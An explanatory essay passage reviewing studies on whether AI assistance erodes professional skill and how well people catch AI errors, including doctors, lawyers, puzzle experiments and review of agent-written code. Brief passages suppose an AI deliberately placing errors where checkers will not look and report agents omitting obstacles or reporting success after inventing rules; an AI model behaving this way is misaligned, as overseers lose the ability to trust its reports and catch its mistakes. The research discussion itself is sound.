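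Orzeszko and colleagues studied six new endoscopists in Poland, three of whom had trained with AI and three without. In each doctor's first 1,000 colonoscopies without AI, those who had trained with it found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also took about a minute longer over each examination, perhaps because they had learned to look carefully in response to the AI's frequent alerts. The AI was the same product that the experienced Polish doctors had used.

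Each group had only three doctors, so the difference between the groups is less precise than the 6,000 patients make it seem. The doctors were not assigned to the groups at random, and one or two naturally careful doctors could account for the result. Even if all three AI-trained doctors had done better than all three of the others, that would happen by chance one time in 20.

Together, these later studies weaken the case that AI causes experienced doctors to lose skill permanently, but they don't rule out that doctors who regularly use AI pay less attention on days without it. For a clinic, a permanent loss of skill would make an AI outage dangerous for months, while reduced attention would make it dangerous perhaps only until doctors readjusted.

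### Patent lawyers

Finding adenomas is mainly a visual task, and the AI in these studies only draws boxes. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) tested generative AI on work that depends more on reasoning. They randomly assigned 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms to work with or without a specialised drafting assistant for three months. Google, where six of the seven researchers work, paid for the trial and supplied the tool.

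The trial's public registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), describes the tasks. Lawyers received an inventor's notes and drawings along with the main claim, the sentence that defines what the patent protects. They had to write five to eight narrower claims and a detailed description of the invention. They then redlined (criticised and corrected) two sample drafts. Experts who didn't know who had used AI scored the results for qualities such as legal strength and technical accuracy.

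Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that lawyers wrote better drafts with the AI, by 0.34 standard deviations after ten days and 0.38 after 90. Junior lawyers (under seven years' experience) improved more than senior ones.

After 90 days, everyone did the redlining without AI. The senior lawyers who had been using AI did 0.45 standard deviations better than those who hadn't. The juniors' drafts had improved most with AI, but without it they did no better on average than juniors who hadn't used it. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* adds that the juniors who had used AI had more strong results and more weak ones. Autor told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, that young professionals should "beware of the illusion of competence".

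For senior lawyers, this is the opposite of deskilling, though perhaps only in reviewing, the one skill tested without AI. Someone who drafts with AI spends much of the day checking and correcting text they didn't write, which is very close to redlining. The seniors may have got better at reviewing because they did more of it, while their ability to write a patent from scratch may have stayed the same or declined. The result is still useful because people who supervise an AI have to review its work.

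The juniors may have lacked the knowledge to tell a good suggestion from a bad one, and so learned little from correcting the AI's drafts. But only 24 juniors did the final task, 17 in the AI group and seven in the group without AI, according to a Korean summary of the paper, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026). With groups this small, the margin of error is roughly 0.9 standard deviations in either direction, so the trial could have missed a large gain or a large loss. Seven people are also too few to show how widely juniors' scores would normally vary, so the apparent split may be due to chance.

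Nordqvist also reports that only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed every stage, and the registration had allowed for up to 350. If lawyers who disliked the AI were more likely to drop out, the results from those who stayed would make the AI look better than it is.

### Customer-support agents

The study of 5,172 customer-support agents is larger and tests people in a more natural way. With the AI assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Riva and colleagues report that the least skilled and least experienced agents improved by 30%, while the most skilled became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly.

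As mentioned earlier, customer support agents kept part of their gains when the AI assistant went down. One advantage of an outage over a laboratory test is that people have a good reason to keep trying, because a customer is still waiting. In the fractions experiments, people who lost their AI could skip the remaining problems without penalty.

The result is more reassuring about learning than about deskilling. The assistant had learned from the firm's best agents, so they had little to learn from it, and they are the ones whose skills might fade. The quality of their work fell slightly while the assistant was running, but that isn't evidence that they had lost any ability. They may have accepted suggestions that were worse than what they would have written themselves.

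### Experienced programmers

The coding trials described earlier don't show whether experienced programmers are losing skills, because none of them tested the same programmers without AI twice, a year apart.

Evidence from other professions is a poor substitute for evidence about programmers. An endoscopist whose clinic switches the AI off on some days still does a lot of unaided work, while some programmers have not written code by hand for months. The airline pilots still flew well by hand but struggled to navigate without the computer, which suggests that programmers could lose some skills and keep others. They might be able to write a loop again within minutes but need longer to recover the ability to trace a fault through a large program. The lawyers' results also raise the possibility that programmers who review an agent's code all day get better at reviewing code while getting worse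 at writing it.

Three months may also be too short to show the full loss of skill. In the toy model of practice and forgetting, if an expert starts doing only 30% of the work by hand and learns nothing from the AI's share, their skill falls from 1.0 to 0.81 after three months and to 0.50 after a year. A three-month study would therefore catch less than 40% of the first year's decline. The model's numbers are invented, but a short study would miss part of any gradual loss.

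A good study would test programmers on writing, debugging and reviewing code before they started using agents, then randomly choose who got access first. It would test everyone again without AI after six months and after a year. Testing them on the day they lost the AI and again a few weeks later would help separate a real loss of skill from a habit that soon fades, which the colonoscopy studies couldn't do.

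Such a study would have to be large. By a common rule of thumb, researchers need about 16 ÷ *d*² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect. For a small effect (*d* = 0.2), that is 400 programmers per group. They could reduce this number by testing people beforehand and comparing each person with their own earlier score. If the scores before and after had a correlation of 0.7, they would need about half as many people, or roughly 200 per group. METR already had trouble recruiting developers who would do even single tasks without AI. Finding 200 who would wait a year to use it would be much harder, and most experienced programmers worth testing have probably started using agents already.

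## Do people notice when the AI is wrong?

Programmers who keep all their skills might still miss an AI's mistakes, because people can know the right answer and accept a wrong one. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with 420 psychology students. The students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated how sure they were. For each student, the researchers then picked a question the student had answered correctly and with high confidence (95% on average), and had an AI recommend the wrong answer. Of the students who discussed the question with the AI for up to five minutes, 42% switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line message that presented the wrong answer as correct. Students in both groups had committed to their own answer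 beforehand, as some cognitive forcing designs require.

The 42% is an extreme case because the researchers told the AI to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make false claims. Some students may also have been right by luck. In two earlier experiments with the same questions, students got 49% right, no better than guessing, and were often very sure of wrong answers too.

Knowledge does offer some protection. In the first conversation of those earlier experiments, students discussed a question they felt sure about. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 84% of the time if it was right and 57% of the time if it was wrong. On questions they were unsure about, the AI was about as persuasive when wrong as when right. Losing a skill therefore probably makes errors harder to notice, but people who keep the skill can still miss them.

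### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

The idea of cognitive surrender comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), which reports three experiments with a total of 1,372 people. Shaw and Nave distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people use the AI to help them think but keep thinking for themselves. Participants solved seven puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

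Participants with AI could choose whether to consult an assistant running on GPT-4o and whether to follow its answers. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

| Experiment | Condition | Solved without AI | Solved when AI was right | Solved when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
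| 2 | No time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| 2 | 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| 3 | No pay for accuracy, no feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| 3 | Pay for accuracy and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The AI figures for the second experiment look more extreme partly because they cover only people who consulted the AI on at least two puzzles.

In the first experiment, people with access to the AI consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave treat following a wrong answer as cognitive surrender.

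But the 80% figure overstates how often the AI led people away from a right answer, because its wrong answer was the one people tend to think of anyway. Someone who thinks "10 cents" and then reads "10 cents" from the AI has not abandoned a better answer. Random assignment allows a fairer estimate. A wrong AI lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points overall, and people consulted it on 52.8% of those puzzles. If the AI made no difference when people didn't consult it, every 100 consultations of a wrong AI led to about 27 fewer right answers (14.3 ÷ 0.528). By that estimate, only about a third of the people who followed a wrong answer would have got the puzzle right alone. Shaw and Nave also infer the lack of scrutiny mainly from people's answers, but someone can examine a bad explanation carefully and still believe it.

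Trusting the assistant was reasonable. Accuracy rose 25.2 points when the AI was right and fell 14.3 points when it was wrong. If people followed it to the same extent however often it was right, an AI that was right on more than about 36% of these puzzles would make them more accurate overall (14.3 ÷ (14.3 + 25.2) ≈ 0.36). Most assistants do far better than that. The experiments show what happens when an AI errs, but they made it err much more often than a good assistant would.

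### Saying "I don't know"

People who can't answer a question can say so, but they lose this option if an AI always supplies an answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments that asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Few people remember such details, and the AI the researchers chose, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question.

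In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. To test whether money would make people more careful, the researchers then offered some participants 10 cents for each right answer, with 10 cents deducted for each wrong one and no change for declining. The results below come from the fourth experiment, in which the researchers reminded people of these rules before every question.

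| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no pay for accuracy | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no pay for accuracy | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, pay for accuracy | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, pay for accuracy | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Under the payment rules, people should decline whenever they think they are more likely to be wrong than right. Participants without AI lost about 3 cents over the six questions, while those with AI lost about 36 cents. Payment made people with AI decline more often and answer more accurately, but it closed only a small part of the gap between the two groups. Payment made little difference in an experiment where the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, as AI summaries do in search engines. In that experiment, people with AI declined 1% of the time without payment and 7% with it, while people without AI declined 35% and 39% of the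 time.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was wrong, people's reluctance to decline to answer cannot be sensible delegation. That seems too strong, because participants could not have known that someone had picked the questions to defeat the AI, and a person who believes an AI is usually right about films has a good reason to answer. The drop in accuracy is better evidence of a problem. Without payment, people with AI got 9% right and people without it got 28%, so some people with AI must have given up answers they knew or would have guessed.

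The effect may be smaller for people who use a better AI. Marcoccia and colleagues gave the questions to three stronger models, including GPT-5.5. All three failed the hardest question but often got the others right. The researchers did not test whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually correct, which is the more common situation.

### Misplaced confidence

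Wrong answers do more damage when people feel sure of them, because they then have no reason to check. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, average confidence was 65% without AI and 77% with it. The AI was right about half the time, and accuracy rose only from 46% to roughly 51%, so confidence rose about twice as much as accuracy. In the third experiment, confidence was 78% without AI and 82% with it, and it was about the same whether the AI was right or wrong. The difference in confidence was much larger on the film questions. Without payment, average confidence was 30 out of 100 for people without AI and 76 for people with it, although the people with AI were right far less often.

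People who perform better with AI can still overestimate how well they did. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which people worked on logic problems from the American law school admission test. AI raised their scores by about 3 points, but they overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Normally the weakest performers overestimate themselves most. With AI this pattern flattened or disappeared, so strong performers also misjudged how well they had done.

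Koch also describes two experiments that suggest where the extra confidence comes from. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Li and colleagues found that people's confidence in their own judgment moved towards the confidence the AI expressed, and stayed there after the AI was removed. An assistant that explains everything at length and never sounds unsure would therefore raise people's confidence both in its answers and in their own judgment, whether or not it was accurate.

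Some of the evidence on coding looks more encouraging, since students who used an agent recognised that they understood their programs less well. But a person can know that they don't understand a program without knowing that it contains a mistake.

### Do pay and feedback help?

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected the AI's wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for participants who got neither the rewards nor the feedback. Shaw and Nave conclude that combining rewards and feedback reduces cognitive surrender but doesn't eliminate it.

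The table of results suggests that pay and feedback made people try harder and do better at the puzzles, but didn't reduce the harm from bad advice. Pay and feedback raised accuracy by 15 points when the AI was wrong and by 22 points when there was no AI. A wrong AI therefore lowered accuracy by 12 points without pay and feedback (42.4 − 30.7) and by 19 points with them (64.2 − 45.5). The figures without AI come from a single puzzle per person, so chance could explain the difference between 12 and 19.

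The experiment also can't show whether the pay or the feedback made people more careful. Jones and colleagues tested feedback without pay. In their experiment where the AI argued against answers students felt sure of, some students first had four conversations in which it was always wrong. Those who learned the right answer after each conversation accepted the AI's next wrong answer 21% of the time, compared with 48% for those who got no feedback. Students without feedback trusted a consistently wrong AI at least as much as a consistently right one, which persuaded 38% of them, though the difference between 48% and 38% could be chance.

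The film experiments paid participants but gave them no feedback, and the pay made only a modest difference. Together, the results suggest that finding out about errors matters more than having money at stake, but the comparison is rough because the experiments used different questions and the payments were small.

People probably notice AI errors much more in some kinds of work than in others. A programmer whose code crashes finds out in seconds, but someone who follows an AI's advice about a pension may not see a poor result for twenty years, and even then won't know whether the advice or the stock market caused it. Jones and colleagues found that trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors, so trust probably stays high where people never see that evidence.

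### Consultants and a misleading business case

Professionals doing a version of their own job can also miss an AI's errors. The best-known evidence is *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, in which Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants with GPT-4. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary between what AI does well and what it does badly, which users often can't see. The study appeared as a working paper in September 2023 and in a journal in March 2026, according to *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute.

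Some consultants developed and marketed a new product, a task GPT-4 could do well. Those with AI completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. Others analysed a business case that the researchers had designed to be too hard for GPT-4, because solving it required combining a spreadsheet with interviews. Business Data Solutions' summary of the study, *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), reports that 84.5% of the consultants without AI found the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in two groups with AI, one of which had also received an introduction to writing prompts.

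MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* correctly reports that the consultants' likelihood of being right fell by 19 percentage points. That is a relative fall of about 23%, though people often report it as "19% less likely".

The business case is better evidence of over-reliance than the puzzles, because nearly all the consultants could evidently solve it themselves. But it was a single case, chosen because the AI would fail at it, so it can't show how often consultants face such cases. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and a current model might well solve the case. The danger now would come from tasks just beyond today's models, which users may be no better at recognising.

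### Are people and AI better together?

On average, a person working with an AI does worse than the better of the two would alone. This wouldn't be expected if people noticed most of the AI's errors and otherwise left it alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23).

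The average hides a large difference. When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One of the pooled studies used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
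| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had little basis for overruling the AI. With the AI's help they scored 4 points below the AI alone, so they must have changed more of its right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. People who supervise an AI can therefore fail by rejecting right answers as well as by accepting wrong ones.

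Most of these experiments used systems older than today's chatbots, often simple classifiers that offered one label and left the decision to a person. Margondai and colleagues caution that averages from this older research may not apply to current systems. The comparison is also a little unfair to the combinations, because it picks the better performer after the results are known, which tends to favour whichever one benefited from chance.

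The pattern nevertheless also appears with newer systems. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI, collecting 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35). The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the agents may have introduced errors, but errors alone are unlikely to have reproduced the earlier result from almost entirely different studies. Combinations did relatively better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, perhaps because nobody then had to second-guess the AI on the part it did best, though other differences between the studies could also explain this.

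### When the AI improves and the checking gets worse

An organisation ultimately cares about the errors that nobody catches. Their number depends on both the AI and the person checking it:

missed errors = AI's error rate × (1 − share of errors the checker catches)

Suppose an AI errs in 10% of cases and the checker catches 60% of its errors. Errors then get through in 4% of cases (10% × 0.4). A better AI errs in only 2% of cases, but the checker, who now rarely finds anything, pays less attention and catches only 20% of the errors. Errors then get through in 1.6% of cases (2% × 0.8). These numbers are invented, but they show that fewer errors can get through even when the checker catches a smaller share of them.

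| Per 1,000 cases | AI errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI, attentive checker | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Better AI, less attentive checker | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Better AI, attentive checker | 20 | 12 | 8 |

Final accuracy rises from 96.0% to 98.4% even though the checker has become much worse, so a manager who looks only at final accuracy would have no reason to suspect a problem. But the checker would have caught half of the 16 missed errors if they had kept paying attention.

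Checking less may still be sensible. The checker used to find about one error in every 17 cases and now finds one in every 250. If a typical error costs a few pounds and a check takes ten minutes, the time is better spent elsewhere. Checking can even make the results worse, if the checker catches 4 errors but wrongly "corrects" 5 of the 980 right answers. This is roughly what happened with the hotel reviews.

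The better AI leaves 16 missed errors instead of 40, but total damage still goes up if each one does more than 2.5 times as much damage as before. This could happen if the AI no longer makes minor mistakes, such as misspelled names, but still makes serious ones, such as a wrong drug dose. Total damage can also go up if the better AI's convenience leads people to use it more. If they use it for 5,000 cases rather than 1,000, 80 errors get through instead of 40.

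Errors that occur together are more dangerous than the same number scattered at random. Sixteen people each making a different mistake in a thousand tax returns is a nuisance, but one AI making the same mistake in every return of a certain type could leave a whole group of people with the wrong bill. The AI's remaining errors may also be harder to spot because they look right to people too, like the wrong answer of 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem. Checkers would then catch a smaller share of the errors even if they paid as much attention as ever.

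Poor checking also does harm when the AI suddenly gets worse, perhaps after a faulty update or because people start using it for a new kind of task. If its error rate returns to 10% while the checker still catches only 20% of errors, 8% of cases contain a missed error, twice as many as at the start. This is the problem Bainbridge described, in which the person has to take over when they are least prepared.

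This arithmetic treats errors as accidents. If an AI were misleading people on purpose, it could put its errors where the checker was least likely to look, and the average catch rate would not predict how many got through. People may also not realise that the errors are deliberate. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who knew that their adviser had been wrong every time thought it was about as likely to be making honest mistakes as following instructions to mislead them.

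## Can programmers supervise code they did not write?

Programmers who supervise a coding agent have an advantage over people who check an AI's answers to puzzles, because they can run the code and see what happens. But a program can work every time anyone tries it and still contain a serious mistake.

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, studied how developers supervise agents. They watched 19 experienced developers work with their usual agents for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw their workflow. The resulting framework has seven stages. Developers plan the work, then monitor the agent or wait. They review the result, and if something is wrong, they tell the agent how to correct it or fix it by hand. Some then update the written instructions the agent will read next time. Park and colleagues adapted the framework from an older one for supervising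 autopilots and industrial robots, which had no separate stage for waiting. While waiting, one developer did other work or watched YouTube.

### One change, from request to repair

To see what the supervisor has to know, suppose an online shop wants to let customers return part of an order and get an automatic refund.

Someone first has to specify what the agent should build, which takes knowledge of the business as well as of code. Suppose a customer buys three shirts at £20 each with a £15 voucher, and pays £45. If one shirt comes back, the shop could refund £20, the listed price, or £15, the share the customer actually paid. If the person writing the specification forgets about vouchers, the agent could choose either amount. If it chooses £20, a customer who returns the shirts one at a time gets £60 back for an order that cost £45.

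The developer then delegates the work, and needs to know which parts of the system the agent may change and what could stop it from finishing. For example, the file with the voucher rules may be missing. The developer loses a minute if the agent reports this, but has no reason to look for a mistake if the agent makes up a rule and reports success. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its new models sometimes failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. A developer who reads only the agent's closing summary can't tell what it leaves out.

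A reviewer needs to know things about the system that the new code doesn't show. For example, payment companies sometimes send the same message twice when a connection drops, so refund code has to check that it hasn't already issued the refund. If an AI agent leaves that check out, every line it wrote may still look right, and only a reviewer who knows about the repeated messages will notice that the check is missing.

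Testing catches mistakes only in the cases someone thinks to try. If a test has the customer return one or two shirts, the refund would be £20 or £40, which would look reasonable because it is less than the customer paid. If the agent also wrote the tests, they probably have £20 per shirt as the expected refund.

To release the change safely, someone has to know which number would reveal a fault and how to limit the damage. The team might first offer automatic refunds to 1% of customers and compare the money going out with the money that came in. Restoring the old code takes minutes, but it won't recover refunds already paid.

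If the shop's software starts paying double refunds, whoever has to repair it needs to know roughly how orders, vouchers and payments work together. They can ask an agent, which may well find the fault, as Claude did with Anthropic's crashing training jobs. They still have to decide whether to switch refunds off in the meantime, and judge whether the proposed fix would also block refunds to customers who are owed money.

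### How the work has changed

In two surveys six months apart, Vella and Blincoe found that engineers were starting to shift from writing code to checking it. Reviewing was the only one of six tasks that engineers said, on average, took more time with AI, and the increase was slight (3.15 on a five-point scale where 3 means no change). Between the surveys, the share of engineers whose main concern about AI was maintainability (how easily people can change the code later) rose from 3% to 19%.

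Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026), in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, asked 48 people who program with AI, 33 of them software engineers, to rate how well 26 statements described their work with and without it. The table gives average ratings for six of the statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| I search documentation or forums | 4.19 | 2.46 |
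| I step through code with a debugger | 3.92 | 2.69 |
| I have control over the design | 4.54 | 3.38 |
| I review other developers' code | 3.92 | 3.25 |
| I lose track of what code is supposed to do | 2.85 | 3.73 |
| I find and fix bugs | 4.15 | 4.04 |

People reported fixing bugs about as much as before, but they made much less use of debuggers, tools that run a program one line at a time. Presumably they now often ask the AI what is wrong. That may be quicker, but stepping through a program also teaches people how it works.

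The drop in reviewing other developers' code seems to contradict Vella and Blincoe, but engineers may now be spending that time reviewing the AI's code. The survey relied on volunteers' memories and impressions, and asking people to rate working with and without AI side by side may have exaggerated the difference. People with at least five years' experience reported much larger changes than newer programmers, most of whom had programmed without AI for two years or less and so had little to compare with.

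### Do people read what agents write?

Teams have a strong incentive to stop reading the code that agents write. In a hypothetical example, a change takes six hours to write and two to review. If an agent cuts the writing to half an hour and review time stays the same, the team works 3.2 times as fast (8 ÷ 2.5). If the review takes four hours because nobody on the team wrote the code, the team works only 1.8 times as fast (8 ÷ 4.5). If the team skips the review, it works 16 times as fast (8 ÷ 0.5). Very large gains in output are hard to get while people still read everything. Michels and colleagues cite data from software teams in which code-review time rose by 441%.

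*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined pull requests, which are proposed code changes, on GitHub. Of 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents, 61% received no review. But many projects review very little of anyone's code, so it is fairer to compare agents' and people's pull requests only in projects that received both.

| Who reviewed the pull request? | Written by an agent | Written by a person |
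|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| AI and people | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |

By this measure, people took part in reviewing agents' code (30.1%) about as often as people's code (30.8%). But when reviewing agents' code, they seem to have spent less of their effort judging it. About a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% of those on people's pull requests. Excluding these and other routine commands, people wrote about 0.43 comments per agent-written pull request and 0.74 per human-written one. These counts still include brief remarks such as "lgtm" (looks good to me).

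Comments are an imperfect measure of reading, because the developer who ran the agent may have read the code carefully before submitting it, and reviewers may read code without commenting. Still, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found a similar pattern in leading open-source AI projects, which produced more code and got fewer human review comments per line. Code from automated accounts got far fewer still.

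When people do review AI-written code, it seems to take them more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The AI's code may have needed more correction, or reviewers may have been more willing to ask for another version because an agent could produce it in minutes.

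### How well do they find mistakes?

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested how well people find bugs in code they did and didn't write. 35 students, academics and developers each wrote one short Java program by hand and another with a chat assistant. For a third program, they only read the description of what it should do. The researchers then planted four or five bugs in each program and asked participants to find them by reading the code without running it.

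| Program | Bugs found | Time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote it by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Wrote it with AI | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Had never seen it | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

The assistant saved about ten minutes of programming per task and added only half a minute to the search for bugs. But participants missed 20% of the bugs in the code they had written with it, compared with 11.5% in the code they had written by hand. Ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially. One of them said, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." Participants ran the program and its tests about as often with the assistant as without it, so they didn't make up for the missed bugs by checking more beforehand.

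The experiment may overstate the benefit of having written the code. The researchers planted the bugs after participants had finished, so participants could sometimes spot a line that had changed. They said they had used memory to find 59% of the bugs they caught in their own code and 34% of those they caught in the AI-assisted code. If an agent makes a mistake in its original version, programmers have no earlier correct line to remember.

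Someone who tells an agent what to build and sees the code only at the end is probably closer to the participants who read code they had not seen before. Those readers missed a third of the bugs, and about one in eight of the places they marked as bugs was fine. The programs were small, and each contained several bugs. A reviewer of real code may have thousands of lines to read and not know whether they contain any bugs.

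### Security

Someone who checks only that a program works can easily miss security flaws, because insecure programs usually work. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes an early test in which about 40% of the programs that GitHub Copilot wrote for security-sensitive tasks were vulnerable. It also describes the 2022 Stanford experiment, in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

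Those tools are obsolete, and the evidence was mixed even then. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) notes that a similar experiment led to partly conflicting conclusions. Mali and colleagues cite another experiment in which Copilot generally made no difference to security for either novices or experienced developers.

More recent figures are still worrying but hard to interpret. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a test in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security checks, and newer and larger models did no better. It also cites a study of 7,703 GitHub files attributed to AI tools, in which 12.1% of the Python files contained at least one detectable weakness. Without matching figures for human-written code, neither number shows that AI writes less secure code than people do. The two also measure different things, since one counts samples produced for a test and the other files in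 real projects. Automatic scanners mostly look for known patterns, so they would probably miss a flaw such as the shop's double refunds.

The amount of code may matter more than its quality. A team that produces eight times as much code with half as many flaws per line still produces four times as many flaws. If the team has no more time for review than before, more flaws will probably reach customers.

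### Cognitive debt

Repairing the shop's refunds requires someone who understands how the system fits together, and a team can lose that understanding without noticing. Storey (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, calls a team's growing ignorance of its own software *cognitive debt*. The older term, technical debt, refers to shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder. Storey argues that a team with tidy code can still be in trouble if nobody remembers what the code was meant to do or how to change it safely. In *Comprehension Debt*, Osmani (2026) gives a similar definition, the gap between how much code exists and how much of it any human understands.

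Storey's main example is a team of students building a product during a university course. By week seven or eight, they couldn't make simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but Storey found that nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. The example illustrates the problem well but is weak evidence about AI, because Storey doesn't say how much of the code AI had written, and student teams could get into this state without using AI.

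Programmers have always depended on code they don't understand. Storey's *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) accepts that no single developer has to understand a whole system, as long as the team shares enough understanding to change it safely. Most programmers who use a library have never read its code, but they can usually rely on the people who maintain it. When an agent writes code that nobody reads, there may be no maintainers to rely on.

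An agent can explain the code on request, which is an advantage over a colleague who has left. But the code often doesn't show why someone chose one approach over another. If that reason came up only in an unsaved conversation with an agent, a later agent can only guess, and its guess may sound convincing.

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by working programmers. The sources describe fixes that take hours because nobody understands the system, engineers who avoid parts of the code they no longer trust, and reviews that become shallower as the amount of code grows. The programmer Willison (2026) reported "getting lost in my own projects" after having AI add whole features without reviewing how they worked.

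These accounts show that some good programmers have the problem, but not how common it is. Tavantzis and colleagues searched for phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", so they mostly found people who were worried about the problem. The number of articles also peaked in March 2026, the month after Storey's post, so some writers may have fit their experience to a newly popular idea.

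Existing measurements cover individuals rather than teams. Mali and colleagues' respondents said they lost track of their code more often with AI, and in the experiments described earlier, people who used more AI help understood their programs less well. To measure cognitive debt in a team, researchers could pick parts of its system at random and ask whether anyone on the team can explain them and predict what a change would do. They would also have to check whether teams that score badly take longer to repair faults, because if those teams don't, their lack of understanding may be harmless.

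Programmers can avoid this ignorance while using agents. Park and colleagues also analysed 102 Reddit discussions, in which some developers said they put most of their effort into planning. One said this gave them a clear understanding of the features and architecture before any code existed. Others said they read the code as the agent worked, or wrote the hardest parts themselves. The discussions came mainly from forums for keen users of agents, so these habits may be unusual.

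### Anthropic's staff and the paradox of supervision

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They said they used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of it. They mostly handed over tasks that were easy to check, unimportant or boring, and kept design decisions for themselves.

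Some people worried that supervising Claude takes the same coding skills they may lose by relying on it, which Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". One was more worried about this than about their own ability to work without AI. As an example of the judgment involved, a security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way". It was the kind of idea a talented junior engineer might have, and only someone with experience would recognise the problem.

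Others disagreed. One engineer accepted that their skills were fading but thought they could get them back if necessary. Another said worrying about getting rusty assumes programming will one day return to how it was before AI, which they doubted. A few people did some problems without Claude to keep in practice.

Some evidence suggests that supervising code depends on coding skill. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, participants took about 37% less time per bug found for each extra point they gave their own coding ability on a five-point scale. Participants with more years of professional experience searched slightly more slowly, so seniority is a poor guide to who can check code. Both results are correlations in a small group.

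It is less clear that using AI erodes reviewing skills. The senior patent lawyers described earlier became better at reviewing drafts after three months of working with AI, possibly because they practised it so much. Programmers who carefully review an agent's code all day might improve in the same way, but those who only check that the tests pass get much less practice.

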